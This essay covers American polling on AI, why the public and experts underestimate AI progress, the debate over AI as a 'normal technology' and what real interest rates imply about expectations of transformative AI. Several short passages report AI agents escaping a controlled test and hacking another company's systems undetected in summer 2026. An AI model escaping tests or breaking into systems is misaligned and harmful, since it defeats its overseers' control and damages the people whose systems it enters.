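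Jain thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters as long as they don't see it in their own lives. He compares it with the overturning of Roe v. Wade, which was unpopular beforehand, but polls didn't show how much it would hurt Republicans until it happened. Helplessness may also matter. A Minnesota truck driver told the Associated Press about AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Someone who feels that way has little reason to vote on the issue. And, as the previous section mentioned, many people who tick "likely" may never have thought about the question before.

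The midterm elections of November 3, 2026 gave a better test, because the people in the exit polls had actually voted. The research firm SSRS, working for a group of news organisations, asked them how much various issues had affected their decision. AI and data centres were reportedly crucial for 23% and a major factor for another 33%. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) gives the combined figure as "over half" and adds that this was not the most crucial issue. Nearly nine in ten called the cost of living crucial or a major factor, according to The Standard's *Top takeaways from the US midterm elections* (2026), and CBS News (2026) gives about the same figure for government corruption.

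The 56% figure is less striking than it sounds for a topic that barely featured in earlier elections, because voters could call as many issues important as they liked. Two issues drew nearly 90%, so most voters evidently chose more than one. The answer "crucial" separates issues better. Majorities of young voters, Latinos and women called the cost of living crucial, according to CBS News (2026), compared with 23% of all voters for AI and data centres. When voters had to pick a single issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second.

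It is impossible to say how many of the 23% were thinking about extinction or loss of control, because the question asked about AI and data centres together. CBS even describes the item as "AI data centers". A farmer who objects to a data centre next to his field and a programmer who expects superintelligence to kill everyone would give the same answer.

The farmer's kind of objection, to a data centre's effects rather than to AI itself, seems to be the more common one, though only 8% of opponents knew of a data centre near their home, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). In a March Quinnipiac poll, people's main reasons for opposing data centres were electricity costs, water use and noise. In another poll, reported by RealClearPolling, 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% blackouts and 21% job losses. But CBS found that voters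 who think AI does more harm than good also oppose data centres in their area. This may be because dislike of AI leads people to oppose the buildings, or because a fight over a building turns them against AI.

### ChatGPT and the warnings of 2023

In November 2021, 37% of Americans told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI. The share was 38% in mid-December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT launched, and rose to 52% by August 2023.

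Pew's two readings show the combined effect of everything that happened in those eight months, so we can't use them to separate the effect of ChatGPT, the obvious explanation, from that of other events. OpenAI also released GPT-4 in that period. In March 2023 Elon Musk and many AI researchers signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems, and in May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war.

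The Existential Risk Observatory's unprompted question is less precise, but it was also asked in between. The share of people naming AI had already risen by April 2023, before the May statement, and showed no clear change over the following year, which included the statement and its worldwide coverage. The statement may have made the idea of extinction from AI more respectable among politicians and journalists, but there is little sign that it led many more people to think of it.

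The warnings didn't turn people steadily against AI either. Pew's figure was 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025, and attitudes in the Bentley-Gallup surveys improved over the same years. More people were using the tools by then, and familiarity may have reassured them. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey, 34% of heavy users expected AI's impact on the country to be negative, compared with 47% of light users and 46% of non-users. But people who like AI are also more likely to use it a lot. Light users were no less negative than non-users, which suggests that using AI isn't enough to win people over.

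### Why opinion soured before the summer of 2026

Public opinion of AI worsened in Quinnipiac's polls between April 2025 and March 2026. Fear for jobs is a more plausible cause than the rogue-agent stories, which appeared the following summer, too late to explain the decline. That fear grew over the same period and by a similar amount, and in the September CBS survey, people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways.

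In August 2025, 71% of 4,446 US adults were concerned about AI "putting too many people out of work permanently", according to Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2025). The US jobless rate was 4.2% in July, so the fear didn't come from mass unemployment. People may have been reacting to predictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in early 2026 of an "unusually painful" disruption in the job market, as Birnbaum notes. People may also have seen AI change their own workplace, or heard of a friend's child who couldn't find a first job. None of these surveys included a question about what made people more worried about jobs.

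The age pattern fits this account reasonably well, since young adults have most of their working lives ahead of them. Americans under 30 cooled on AI the most in the Bentley-Gallup survey, and 65% of them called AI bad for society in the ABC poll, compared with 53% of people aged 40 and over. But in Fox News' January 2026 poll, voters aged 65 and over were more likely than those under 30 to say that the use of AI was moving too fast.

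### Rogue agents, resignations and calls to slow down

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems, and that neither company had noticed at first. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. The big AI companies then called for slower development and more oversight. By September 20, a Reuters/Ipsos poll had found that 69% of Americans said they had followed the news about those calls. Some were probably exaggerating, as people do when pollsters ask whether they follow the news, but the story clearly reached a large audience.

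If these events had shocked the public, answers to the repeated poll questions should have changed. The Reuters/Ipsos figure for AI's negative impact reached its highest level since the series began in March, but it rose just 3 points from August, with a 95% interval of about −1 to 7. Quinnipiac's figure for harm in daily life was 2 points lower at the end of September than in March. But that question isn't well suited to detecting a change in fear of catastrophe, because someone who has just learned that AI agents can break out of a test may still expect AI to be useful in their own life.

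Views on the pace of AI had also formed before the summer's events. In February, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). YouGov (2026) reports that 71% said it was moving too fast in a poll on May 9–11. In October, after the summer's events, AP-NORC's figure was 64%. The three polls asked different questions, so they can't rule out a modest increase. Pew let people say they weren't sure, and 16% did. Excluding them would raise Pew's figure to 75%, higher than AP-NORC's.

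Most of the public supported a slowdown about a year before the companies did. In May 2025, 77% of 2,123 adults wanted businesses to "take AI creation slowly and get it right the first time", according to AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025). That wording is hard to disagree with, since few people would want a company to get it wrong. But in the Future of Life Institute's survey of 2,000 adults that autumn, nearly three-quarters also favoured slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds favoured an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe.

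Only the Observatory's series moved a lot, rising 10 points between December 2025 and summer 2026. That rise and the flat results elsewhere would both make sense if the incidents reminded people of a danger without changing their overall view of AI, which was already poor. This reading is tentative because the Observatory's sample is small and its summer round ended before the September resignation and most of the calls to slow down.

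Comparing the 69% who followed those calls with everyone else wouldn't establish what effect the calls had, since people who were already worried about AI are more likely to read about it. Three-quarters of the public also have little or no trust in the companies' leaders, which makes it harder for the companies to deliver a warning. Some people may find a warning more convincing when it comes from a company that would lose money by slowing down, while others may suspect the company of trying to keep out competitors. Interviewing the same people before and after the news would be a better way to measure its effect, and Annenberg could do this with the panel it questioned in the spring and summer.

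## Why people misjudge the speed of AI progress

Most Americans say that AI is developing too fast, but that doesn't show how fast they think it is developing. Forecasts do, and anyone can later compare them with what happened. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and members of the public about METR's 80% time horizon for software tasks, which stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. These were the median answers:

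| Group | Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | Year in which it reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |

On May 8, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. That was already above the public's forecast for December and within half an hour of the other two forecasts.

The public and specialists differed by only half an hour on the length of task AI would handle in 2026, but by nine years on when it would handle 8-hour tasks, so they disagree most about the long term. It is too early to tell whether the 2037 forecast is right. The gap may be even wider for ordinary adults, because the Institute's public group, though weighted to match the US population, consists largely of people who took an active part in earlier research.

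The public's expectations have also moved less than those of superforecasters and experts. The Institute asked panellists twice, nine months apart, to place AI's impact by 2040 on a scale where credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. Superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, while the public's rose only from 7.18 to 7.25.

The public doesn't always expect slower change than experts do. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when three companies with no more than five employees would each be worth $10 billion. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports median answers of 2031 for the public, 2032 for experts and 2033 for superforecasters.

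### Specialists were too slow as well

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%, according to a post by the Institute (2025). AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Expertise didn't help much in general, as the two groups were about equally accurate across 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, according to the Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

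Experts also guessed too low in the Forecasting Research Institute's late-2025 survey. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the problems in a hard programming benchmark in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. But the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The previous best models had each solved only one, and three different problems between them. The Institute therefore warns that the jump looks larger than the real improvement.

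The largest forecasting error may be in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would first solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that an AI system appears to have solved one in September 2026, although mathematicians may need years to validate the result.

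Benjamin Todd founded 80,000 Hours, which encourages people to work on risks from AI. He reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and experts somewhat less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. When they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months. Todd also underestimated progress. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

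Even people who measure AI for a living can be surprised by how fast it progresses. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's staff did not expect the acceleration their colleagues reported from inside Anthropic in November (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI systems building better AI systems). The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, while METR's estimate was about 2.

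One group of forecasters did much better. At the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey that AI Digest had advertised on X and in its newsletter. Half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results:

| Measure | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
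| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

These enthusiasts were nearly right about mathematics, underestimated revenue, and greatly overestimated how worried the public would become. Respondents who expected human-level machines after 2030 scored about as well as those who expected them sooner. Accurate forecasts over one year are therefore weak evidence of who will be right over twenty years.

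Some forecasters predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the scenario they had helped write and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace it described. They later raised this estimate to about 75%.

### Adding when one should multiply

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate how fast a quantity grows when it multiplies by a constant factor each period. It has the best experimental support of any explanation for why people underestimate the speed of AI progress, although the classic experiments were about pollution and money.

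In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) showed people a pollution index that rose from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years, and asked what it would be five years later. The index multiplies by about 2.7 each year, so the answer is roughly 22,000. Adding the last rise of 93 each year gives 613. In tasks like this, it was common for two-thirds of participants to give answers below a tenth of the correct value. Telling them how exponential growth works did not help, and people with daily experience of growth processes did no better.

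*Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) found the same error in US household surveys. Interviewers asked people how much they would expect to repay in total for $1,000 worth of furniture, paid off in 12 monthly instalments, and what interest rate that implied. Nearly everyone underestimated the rate. For example, a buyer who repays $1,200 may think the rate is 20%, but it is about 35%, because the debt shrinks every month and averages a little over half of the $1,000. Households that made larger errors borrowed more and saved less than otherwise similar households.

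Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, paid a representative sample of Americans for accurate answers and still found a large bias. About a third of them ignored compounding altogether. In their model, a person who sees something grow at rate i per period expects it to have multiplied after T periods by

(1 + αi)^T + (1 − α)iT,

where α measures how far the person takes compounding into account. With α = 1 the formula gives the correct answer, (1 + i)^T. With α = 0 it gives 1 + iT, which is a straight line.

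Suppose an AI system has a time horizon of 4 hours and that horizon doubles every four months. Each doubling adds 100%, so i = 1, and two years contain six four-month periods.

| How the person extends the trend | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|
| Full compounding (α = 1) | 256 hours |
| Half-way (α = 0.5) | about 58 hours |
| No compounding (α = 0) | 28 hours |
| Adding last year's gain twice | 11 hours |

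A year earlier the horizon was half an hour, so it grew by 3.5 hours in a year. Two more years at that pace would bring it from 4 hours to 11. The model's straight-line projection is higher because it repeats the 4-hour gain projected for the next four months instead of last year's slower pace. In working time, 11 hours is about a day and a half, and 256 hours is more than six weeks.

A low forecast doesn't prove that someone made this mistake. If the horizon doubles every seven months instead of every four, it reaches only about 43 hours after two years, and someone who expects growth to level off can forecast even less without making an arithmetic error. But an exponential curve fitted the horizons of models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line did, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports no sign of a slowdown.

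The bias is also too small to explain why the public's median date for reaching 8 hours was 2037. The public's median forecast for 2026 implied a gain of 1.5 hours in just over eight months. A person who ignored compounding completely and kept adding hours at that rate would reach 8 hours in spring 2029, about eight years before the public's date. Continued doubling at the rate implied by the forecast would reach it around the end of 2027. This comparison is rough, because the two medians may come from different people. But many respondents must either have expected progress to stall or have named a distant year without connecting it to their first answer. The experts' median date, 2030, was also later than a straight-line extension of their own forecast, which reaches 8 hours in autumn 2028.

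Specialists make similar mistakes. Todd says he had not fully appreciated that, on a steady exponential trend, a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. His forecasts became more accurate once he corrected this and stopped assuming that the fast progress since 2024 might slow to the older trend.

### Other explanations, mostly conjecture

Many people know AI from a free chatbot or from one disappointing attempt a few years ago. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, a year-old system can complete tasks only an eighth as long as the current one can. Its users would have an outdated idea of what AI can do, but they might still judge the speed of progress correctly, because someone who is always a year behind sees the same improvements a year late. People who tried AI once and gave up would see no improvement. This explanation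 is a conjecture without a direct test, such as giving a random half of a sample the best current system for a month and comparing the two halves' forecasts.

Everyone outside the AI companies misjudges the speed of AI progress to some degree, because the companies use stronger systems internally than they sell. Anthropic earlier put its acceleration at 1.7 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure on Anthropic's own index was higher, at 1.9 times, because METR included models that the company hadn't released.

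Progress may also be fastest in fields that outsiders can't judge. A hairdresser who can judge a chatbot's birthday message can't tell an important proof from a trivial one. This too is a conjecture, and it can't be the whole explanation, because AI researchers are much better placed to follow progress in mathematics and their forecasts were still wrong by decades. Todd attributes his own error partly to assuming that coming up with new ideas would be much harder for AI than solving difficult problems with known answers.

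Another conjecture is that obvious mistakes hide AI's strengths. Its abilities are very uneven, even among tasks of similar length. METR looked at tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, and found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who tries a task it always fails could reasonably conclude that GPT-5 is useless, and trying again would reinforce that belief. Someone who sees only the successes would overestimate it. Infobae reports that Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered these polls very weak evidence and estimated a speedup of about 2 times for the company as a whole.

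Disagreement among experts may give people a reason to ignore all of them. Nobody appears to have tested this for the speed of AI progress, and it doesn't fit the Institute's survey very well. People who averaged the experts' views would give answers in the middle of the experts' range, but the public's median date for 8-hour tasks was seven years later than the experts' and nine years later than the superforecasters'.

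Hype is easier to document than its effect on the public, which is still conjecture. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), a website that grades prominent predictions, had settled five by September 2026 and marked four as wrong. The four include Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The website picks the most publicized claims, so its score is a poor guide to AI forecasting in general. But these are the claims most people hear, and someone who has seen four of them fail has some reason to doubt the next.

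Disappointment with an AI product seems to change some people's minds. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in an essay that AI will change society gradually, and interest in it surged after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) suspect that the release had disappointed some readers. They found this reaction strange, since their argument doesn't depend on the quality of any one product.

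People may also avoid the subject because it makes them think about death. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) bases this idea on terror management theory, which holds that people reminded of death defend their existing view of the world and dismiss the message. Psychologists have tested the theory many times in other settings, with mixed results. *Many Labs 4* (Klein and colleagues, 2022) repeated one of its classic experiments across many laboratories and found little or no effect. As an explanation for why people misjudge the speed of AI, it is a weak conjecture. The public gave a much later date than specialists did even on a question that doesn't mention death, about how long a programming task an AI system can complete. A third of Americans also told ABC's pollsters that they see a high risk of human extinction.

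Finally, there may be no event that everyone would accept as a warning. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) cites a 1968 experiment by Latané and Darley in which smoke drifted into a room where people were filling in forms. Of those who were alone, 75% reported it, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm is useful more because it lets people leave without embarrassment than because it tells them about a fire. He expects no such signal for AI because he thinks that, even shortly before the decisive advance, experts will still disagree about what each advance means.

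Latané and Darley tested how bystanders behave, but Yudkowsky's extension of their work to AI is still a conjecture. The summer of 2026 fits his conjecture fairly well, since most poll answers hardly changed after the rogue-agent stories, although most people already thought AI was moving too fast. Among specialists, METR's report on Anthropic came closer to being an alarm, and Zvi writes that it led many to expect faster progress.

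### The case for discounting the benchmarks

People who are unimpressed by AI's test scores may be right. Narayanan and Kapoor made the best-known case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, and they accept that it could transform society. But they reject the idea of AI as a separate, highly autonomous species that might become superintelligent.

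Their main premise is that AI's abilities improve at one speed and society puts them to use at another. In an interview with O’Reilly, in *Is AI a "Normal Technology"?*, Narayanan divides the process into four stages:

- Invention improves what AI models can do.
- Product development turns a model into something that people can rely on, which is hard because language models are unpredictable and users expect software to work the same way every time.
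- In diffusion, early users find out what the product is good for and where it fails.
- In adaptation, whole industries reorganise and lawmakers change the rules, which takes longest.

In law, a new language model is an invention, and a legal research tool that uses it is a product. Persuading firms to adopt the tool widely is diffusion, as the law journal Jotwell explains in its summary of the argument. Each of these stages can delay the next, so a model that is twice as good may not change a firm's work twice as fast.

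The first factories to switch to electricity gained little from it, because they were built around one large central steam engine. The big gains came when owners realised that electricity could power many small machines, each placed where it was needed. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says AI faces so many bottlenecks like this that its effects, good and bad, will take decades.

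On this view, a benchmark measures only the first stage. METR, which runs the best-known benchmark, largely agrees, and says an 8-hour horizon would not mean AI can automate all jobs. The people it times are new to the project, as a freelancer would be. Its tasks have clear instructions and are scored automatically, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that no program can grade. AI agents do substantially worse when METR judges the quality of their work as a whole.

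oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that the conclusion doesn't follow. Effects may arrive gradually at first and then stop being gradual, so a slow start can't show that AI belongs with electricity. Electricity could not improve itself, either, and AI might. Narayanan partly concedes this. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he says that the framework holds unless there is some break with the past, for example through recursive self-improvement. But he adds that no milestone in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

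Slow adoption would justify discounting AI's impact by 2040, which the public rates lower than specialists do. It can't justify the date of 2037, because the Institute asked when AI would pass a software test, which belongs to the invention stage. Respondents may have pictured real work instead. Getting from the 16 minutes that Naam estimates for real tasks at OpenAI to 8 hours takes almost five doublings. AI would reach 8 hours in 2029 if the length doubled every seven months, and in 2037 only if each doubling took more than two years.

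### What the evidence of 2026 adds

Workplace evidence gives some support to both sides. Economists Justine Hastings, Chad Syverson and Seth Zimmerman found a clear gap between companies' adoption of AI and the returns they had hoped for, according to Gilbane Advisor's *deployment failure, computing limits, scraping news* (2026). The economists attributed the gap to poor coordination between departments, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Todd, who thinks nearly everyone underestimated AI, also notes that it hasn't yet had large effects on economic output or employment.

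AI adoption has been faster than forecasters expected. Most of the forecasters Todd reviewed expected workers to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. Revenue shows that customers are willing to pay for AI, but not that they produce more with it, since a company can buy subscriptions for every employee without anyone working faster.

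The results from AI research itself are also mixed. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which volunteers had long competed. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the best two managed improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. Human contributors used roughly $2,500 of work and computing for each 1%, so they might have achieved about 4% for $10,000. METR stresses that the human figure is very uncertain, and the volunteers had found the easier improvements before the models started.

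METR's report on Anthropic's faster progress warns that the company's index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the improvement. Infobae notes that Anthropic's researchers still use their models mainly as assistants. Employees feel 12 times faster while the company is twice as fast, which is roughly what one would expect if other steps in the work hold people up.

### Predictions that would separate the two views

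Other measurements could settle the dispute, but higher benchmark scores won't, because Narayanan and Kapoor also expect them. A stable job market in 2027 won't either, since Todd expected most of the economy to carry on as usual for a while.

| Measurement | If AI is a normal technology | If AI soon speeds up its own development |
|---|---|---|
| Length of real tasks that AI completes inside AI companies | Keeps falling behind the benchmark trend | Starts to catch up |
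| Rate of progress at AI companies | Levels off as work that needs human judgment becomes the bottleneck | Keeps rising well beyond twice the earlier rate |
| Employment and productivity after a company automates its AI research | Change over decades | Change within a few years |

The length of real tasks is the easiest of these to track, because OpenAI now publishes figures for it. According to Naam, it grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied. The slower growth supports the view of AI as a normal technology, but five months is a short period, and changes in the tasks that employees hand over to AI could affect the result.

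These measurements are of little use for judging the risk of disasters that don't depend on adoption. A hospital has to retrain its staff and rewrite its procedures before it benefits from AI, but an AI agent can break into the hospital's computers even if the hospital hasn't adopted AI. Narayanan thinks bottlenecks slow down harm as well as benefits, but the agents that hacked another company in July 2026 met few of them.

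## What interest rates would show if investors expected transformative AI

Bond prices can help show whether investors expect AI to change the economy gradually, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, or abruptly. Investors lend to governments for 30 years or longer, and the interest they accept depends partly on what they think will happen in that time. The relevant measure is the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus expected inflation. The US government sells bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices, so their yields measure the real rate fairly directly.

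Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that expecting transformative AI would push long-term real rates up, whether investors hope for prosperity or fear extinction. The argument first appeared in January 2023 in a forum post by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish. It has five steps:

1. Transformative AI would either make people much richer or kill everyone. The authors take the good outcome to be world economic growth of more than 30% a year.
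2. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, because they will need the money less later. People who expect to be dead have no use for savings.
3. If people save less, there is less money to lend, and borrowers have to pay more interest.
4. Long-term real rates are low.
5. Traders can make a fortune by being right about interest rates, so the rates reflect what is publicly known about AI.

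If all five steps hold, transformative AI is unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years. The paper's one alternative is that step 5 fails and markets badly underestimate AI. Most later critics have disputed steps 2 and 3 instead.

### From saving to a formula

A medical student who expects to earn a surgeon's salary in ten years may borrow now, because $1,000 matters more to her today than it will then. Her loan alone doesn't move the interest rate. But if everyone expected to become rich at the same time, nearly everyone would want to borrow and hardly anyone would want to lend. The rate would rise until enough people decided to borrow less or lend more.

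Economists usually assume that an extra dollar is worth C^(−γ) to a person who consumes C. With γ = 2, doubling her consumption makes an extra dollar worth only a quarter as much to her. The interest rate settles where people are indifferent between spending a dollar now and lending it for a year:

C₀^(−γ) = e^(r − ρ − δ) × E[C₁^(−γ)]

C₀ is consumption now, C₁ is consumption next year, and E is the average over everything that might happen. The lender gets back e^r dollars, where r is the real interest rate. She values them less because she is impatient (ρ) and because humanity may be extinct by then (δ is the yearly chance of that). If growth, measured in logarithms, follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, taking logarithms of both sides gives

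r = ρ + δ + γμ − ½γ²σ².

The real interest rate equals impatience, plus the yearly chance of extinction, plus expected growth multiplied by people's aversion to uneven consumption, minus a term for uncertainty. The formula comes from Chow and colleagues, except that they use different letters and include extinction in ρ.

The uncertainty term is negative because people save more when they are unsure how well off they will be. In normal times it is tiny, lowering the rate by 0.08 points with γ = 2 and σ = 2%. If AI raised σ to 10%, the term would lower the rate by 2 points, enough to offset the effect of one extra point of expected growth.

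The formula is more useful for estimating changes in the real interest rate than its level. With γ = 2, growth of 2% alone should add 4 percentage points to the rate, yet the US 30-year real rate has stayed below 3% for about 20 years. The authors use γ = 1, and their model still gave 2.8% for a world without transformative AI when the actual rate was 1.6%. They regard this as a known weakness of such a simple model and look only at how much AI would add to the rate.

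### Three cases

Suppose everyone became certain that the economy would grow by 10% a year instead of 2%. With γ = 2, the real rate would rise by 2 × 8 = 16 percentage points, for example from 2% to 18%. The rise would be obvious, since real rates in the paper's data never went above 5%.

A 10% chance of human extinction over 20 years would raise interest rates much less. Lenders would need compensation for the chance of never collecting, but that compensation would be spread over 20 years. The yearly chance is −ln(0.9)/20, or about 0.5%, so rates would rise by about half a percentage point. A 10% chance within a decade, roughly what Evan Hubinger warned of in September, would add about 1 point to a ten-year rate.

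The third case is a 20% chance of 10% growth and an 80% chance of 2% growth. The correct way to find the interest rate is to average bond prices rather than rates. If the rate without AI is 2%, a promise of $1 in 30 years is worth about 55 cents today. If growth is certain to be fast and the rate is 18%, it is worth less than half a cent. Weighting the two values by 80% and 20% gives 44 cents, which corresponds to an interest rate of about 2.7%, a rise of 0.7 points. Averaging the rates would overstate the rise as 3.2 points, a fifth of the 16-point difference.

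Fast growth makes the old bond almost worthless, but the bond's value can't fall below zero. A chance p of transformative AI therefore adds at most −ln(1 − p)/T to the rate on a T-year bond, whether AI brings 10% growth, 30% growth or extinction.

| Chance of 10% growth | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 2.2% |
| 20% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 4.3% |
| 90% | 9.4% |
| 100% | 18.0% |

The model in the forum post behaves in the same way. Chow and colleagues found that a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2043 adds 0.5 percentage points to the 30-year rate, a 20% chance adds 1.1 and a 45% chance adds about 3. (These increases are somewhat larger than those in the table because the chances keep growing after 2043.) A much shorter timeline, with a 50% chance by 2027 and the same yearly odds afterwards, adds 13 points. The predicted rate hardly depends on whether AI turns out well or badly.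 Raising the chance that it would kill everyone from 0% to 100% increased the rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

### Where real rates stand

The US 30-year real rate rose from −0.4% at the start of 2022 to 1.6% at its end. On March 31, 2026, it was 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years, as Halperin noted in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026).

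This is almost exactly the rate in the third case, but investors may not see a 20% chance of explosive growth, because nobody can observe what the rate would be without AI. A rate of 2.75% fits a 20% chance if the rate without AI would be 2%, and no chance if it would be 2.75%. It fits a 50% chance only if the rate without AI would be about 0.5%, close to the average for 2022, and a 90% chance only if it would be about −4.7%. That last rate is well below even the −2.4% on the 50-year inflation-linked bond that Britain sold in autumn 2021, when rates were extraordinarily low.

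Today's rates are therefore strong evidence that investors as a group don't confidently expect transformative AI, and weaker evidence that they don't give it even odds. They are almost no evidence against investors giving it a 5% or 10% chance. A pension fund could believe that AI has a one-in-twenty chance of ending humanity within 30 years and still price its bonds as it does today, because that belief would add less than 0.2 percentage points to interest rates.

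Halperin similarly thinks that interest rates rule out growth of 10% to 30% any time soon, but that growth of 5% would be hard to detect in them, even though that would be astounding for the United States. He suspects that rates have risen since the pandemic mainly because central banks were fighting inflation.

### Does growth raise rates in practice?

Chow and colleagues tested the link between expected growth and real interest rates using ten-year forecasts of growth and inflation from 89 countries. They took real rates from inflation-linked bonds where available and otherwise subtracted forecast inflation from ordinary rates. In nearly every version of the test, countries and periods with higher expected growth had clearly higher real rates. Each extra percentage point of expected growth was associated with a real rate 0.2 to 1 percentage points higher, with an average of 0.53.

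That average is awkward for the argument because, in the simplest version of the theory, it is an estimate of γ. If γ is about 0.5 rather than 2, certain growth of 10% would add about 4 points to the rate instead of 16, and a 20% chance of it would lift a 2% rate to about 2.5%. The true γ may well be higher, since errors in measuring expected growth make its link to interest rates look weaker than it is. The authors don't put much weight on the exact number.

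The data also cover only ordinary changes in growth. The analysis excludes as outliers cases in which expected growth moved by more than half a percentage point between two surveys, and transformative AI would mean a change at least 16 times as large. Expected growth explained between 1% and 27% of the variation in real rates, depending on the version of the analysis, so other forces usually matter more. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) reports that earlier studies found a modest or even negative link between growth and real rates, but notes that those studies looked at shorter-term rates or measured inflation differently.

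There is less evidence about extinction risk. Individuals seem to plan less for a future they don't expect to see. When a new AIDS treatment in Malawi lengthened people's lives, they saved more and spent more on education. In the United States, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. But a person who dies early usually leaves relatives who can use the savings, while extinction would leave no one to use them. In the forum post, Chow and colleagues report finding essentially no studies of how existential risk affects real rates.

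### Why share prices are a weaker signal

Investors' expectations are harder to infer from the share prices of AI companies than from inflation-linked bonds, although the shares get far more attention. The simplest formula for a share's value is P = D/r, where D is the yearly profit per share and r is the rate at which investors discount future money. A share that earns $5 a year is worth $100 at a discount rate of 5%. If AI quadruples the profit to $20 but also raises the discount rate by the 16 percentage points from the first case, the share is worth $20/0.21, or about $95. The price can therefore fall even when investors become much more optimistic about AI.

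Whether share prices overall rise or fall on news of faster growth depends on γ. If γ is above 1, the discount rate rises by more than growth does, and share prices fall. (One sentence in the 2023 paper reverses this condition, but the example that follows it matches the version here.) Economists disagree about whether γ is above 1.

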